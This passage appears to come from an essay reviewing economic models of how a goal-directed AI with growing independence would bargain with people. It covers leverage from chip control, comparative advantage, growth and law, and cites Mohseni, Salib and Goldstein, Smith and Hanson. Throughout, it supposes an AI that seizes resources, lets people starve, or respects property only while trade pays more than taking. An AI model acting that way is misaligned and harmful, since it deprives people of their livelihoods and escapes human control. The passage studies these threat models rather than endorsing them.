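So far we have treated people as a single party, but an AI may depend on some of them much more than on others. Suppose it needs an input that any of several similar groups can supply. If one group asks for a good price, another will undercut it, like the deckhands competing for one job. Each group ends up with its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. A supplier can do better only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if all the suppliers bargain together.

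Mohseni works through an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's computing and its supply chain.

| AI's independence | Care needed to keep this group above its baseline | Care needed to keep everyone else above theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more in a conflict. If everyone else matched the group in both respects, they would need no care from the AI at an independence of 0.5. So control of computing doesn't produce the whole gap. But the owners of the only chip factory would be in a stronger position than millions of office workers, because the AI could replace one office worker with another.

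Restricting access to chips, as some propose for keeping AI under control, may preserve human leverage, but that leverage belongs to whoever controls the chips. Everyone else then depends on how that group treats them, and people could appear to be doing well on average even if most were worse off than before.

### Comparative advantage, growth and law

Economists often point out that people can gain from trade with someone who is better than they are at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost work. In the same way, an AI whose goal was to use all its computing power to find primes might pay people to maintain its servers.

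Salib and Goldstein recognize that this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of AI chips, people don't compete with it, because they don't need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to maintain the servers itself and let people starve. The economics writer Noah Smith also thinks comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid jobs, but he makes a similar exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing.

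Mohseni replies that having something to sell isn't enough. Suppose people's maintenance work raises the AI's output from 97 to 100, and people need 10 per cent of the resources. The AI will give up at most 3 per cent for their work, which is too little. When tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules in the United States, most of the animals disappeared, even though they could still pull a plough. Competition between AIs for human workers wouldn't help much, because no AI would bid more than 3 per cent.

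The model may exaggerate the conflict because it treats all resources as one stock. An AI that was short only of chips would lose little by leaving people their farmland. But chip factories and data centres need land and energy, so an AI that wanted more and more computing would probably want those too.

Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to satisfy people. If they needed only a thousandth, an AI that was 99 per cent independent could still gain by trading with them, provided that share also kept them productive. A fully independent AI with a capability of 1,000 would need a care of at least 0.61 instead of 0.994. But growth doesn't give an AI with no care a reason to leave people even that thousandth. Mohseni also doubts that the share can keep shrinking, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

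The economist Robin Hanson hopes that if people and AIs accept the same laws, people could live on income from what they own after their work has lost its value. Salib and Goldstein's contracts would work in a similar way. But an AI has a selfish reason to respect people's property only while it gains more from trading with them than from taking what they have, or while it would lose too much by breaking the law. If neither is true, somebody else has to enforce the law. If that were another AI, people would depend on how much it cared about them. Designers could instead build obedience to the law into the AI, but that would be another way of aligning it with people.

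AI may instead remain a tool without goals of its own. In that case, the people who control it take its place in the bargaining model, and what everyone else gets depends on how much those people need or care about them.
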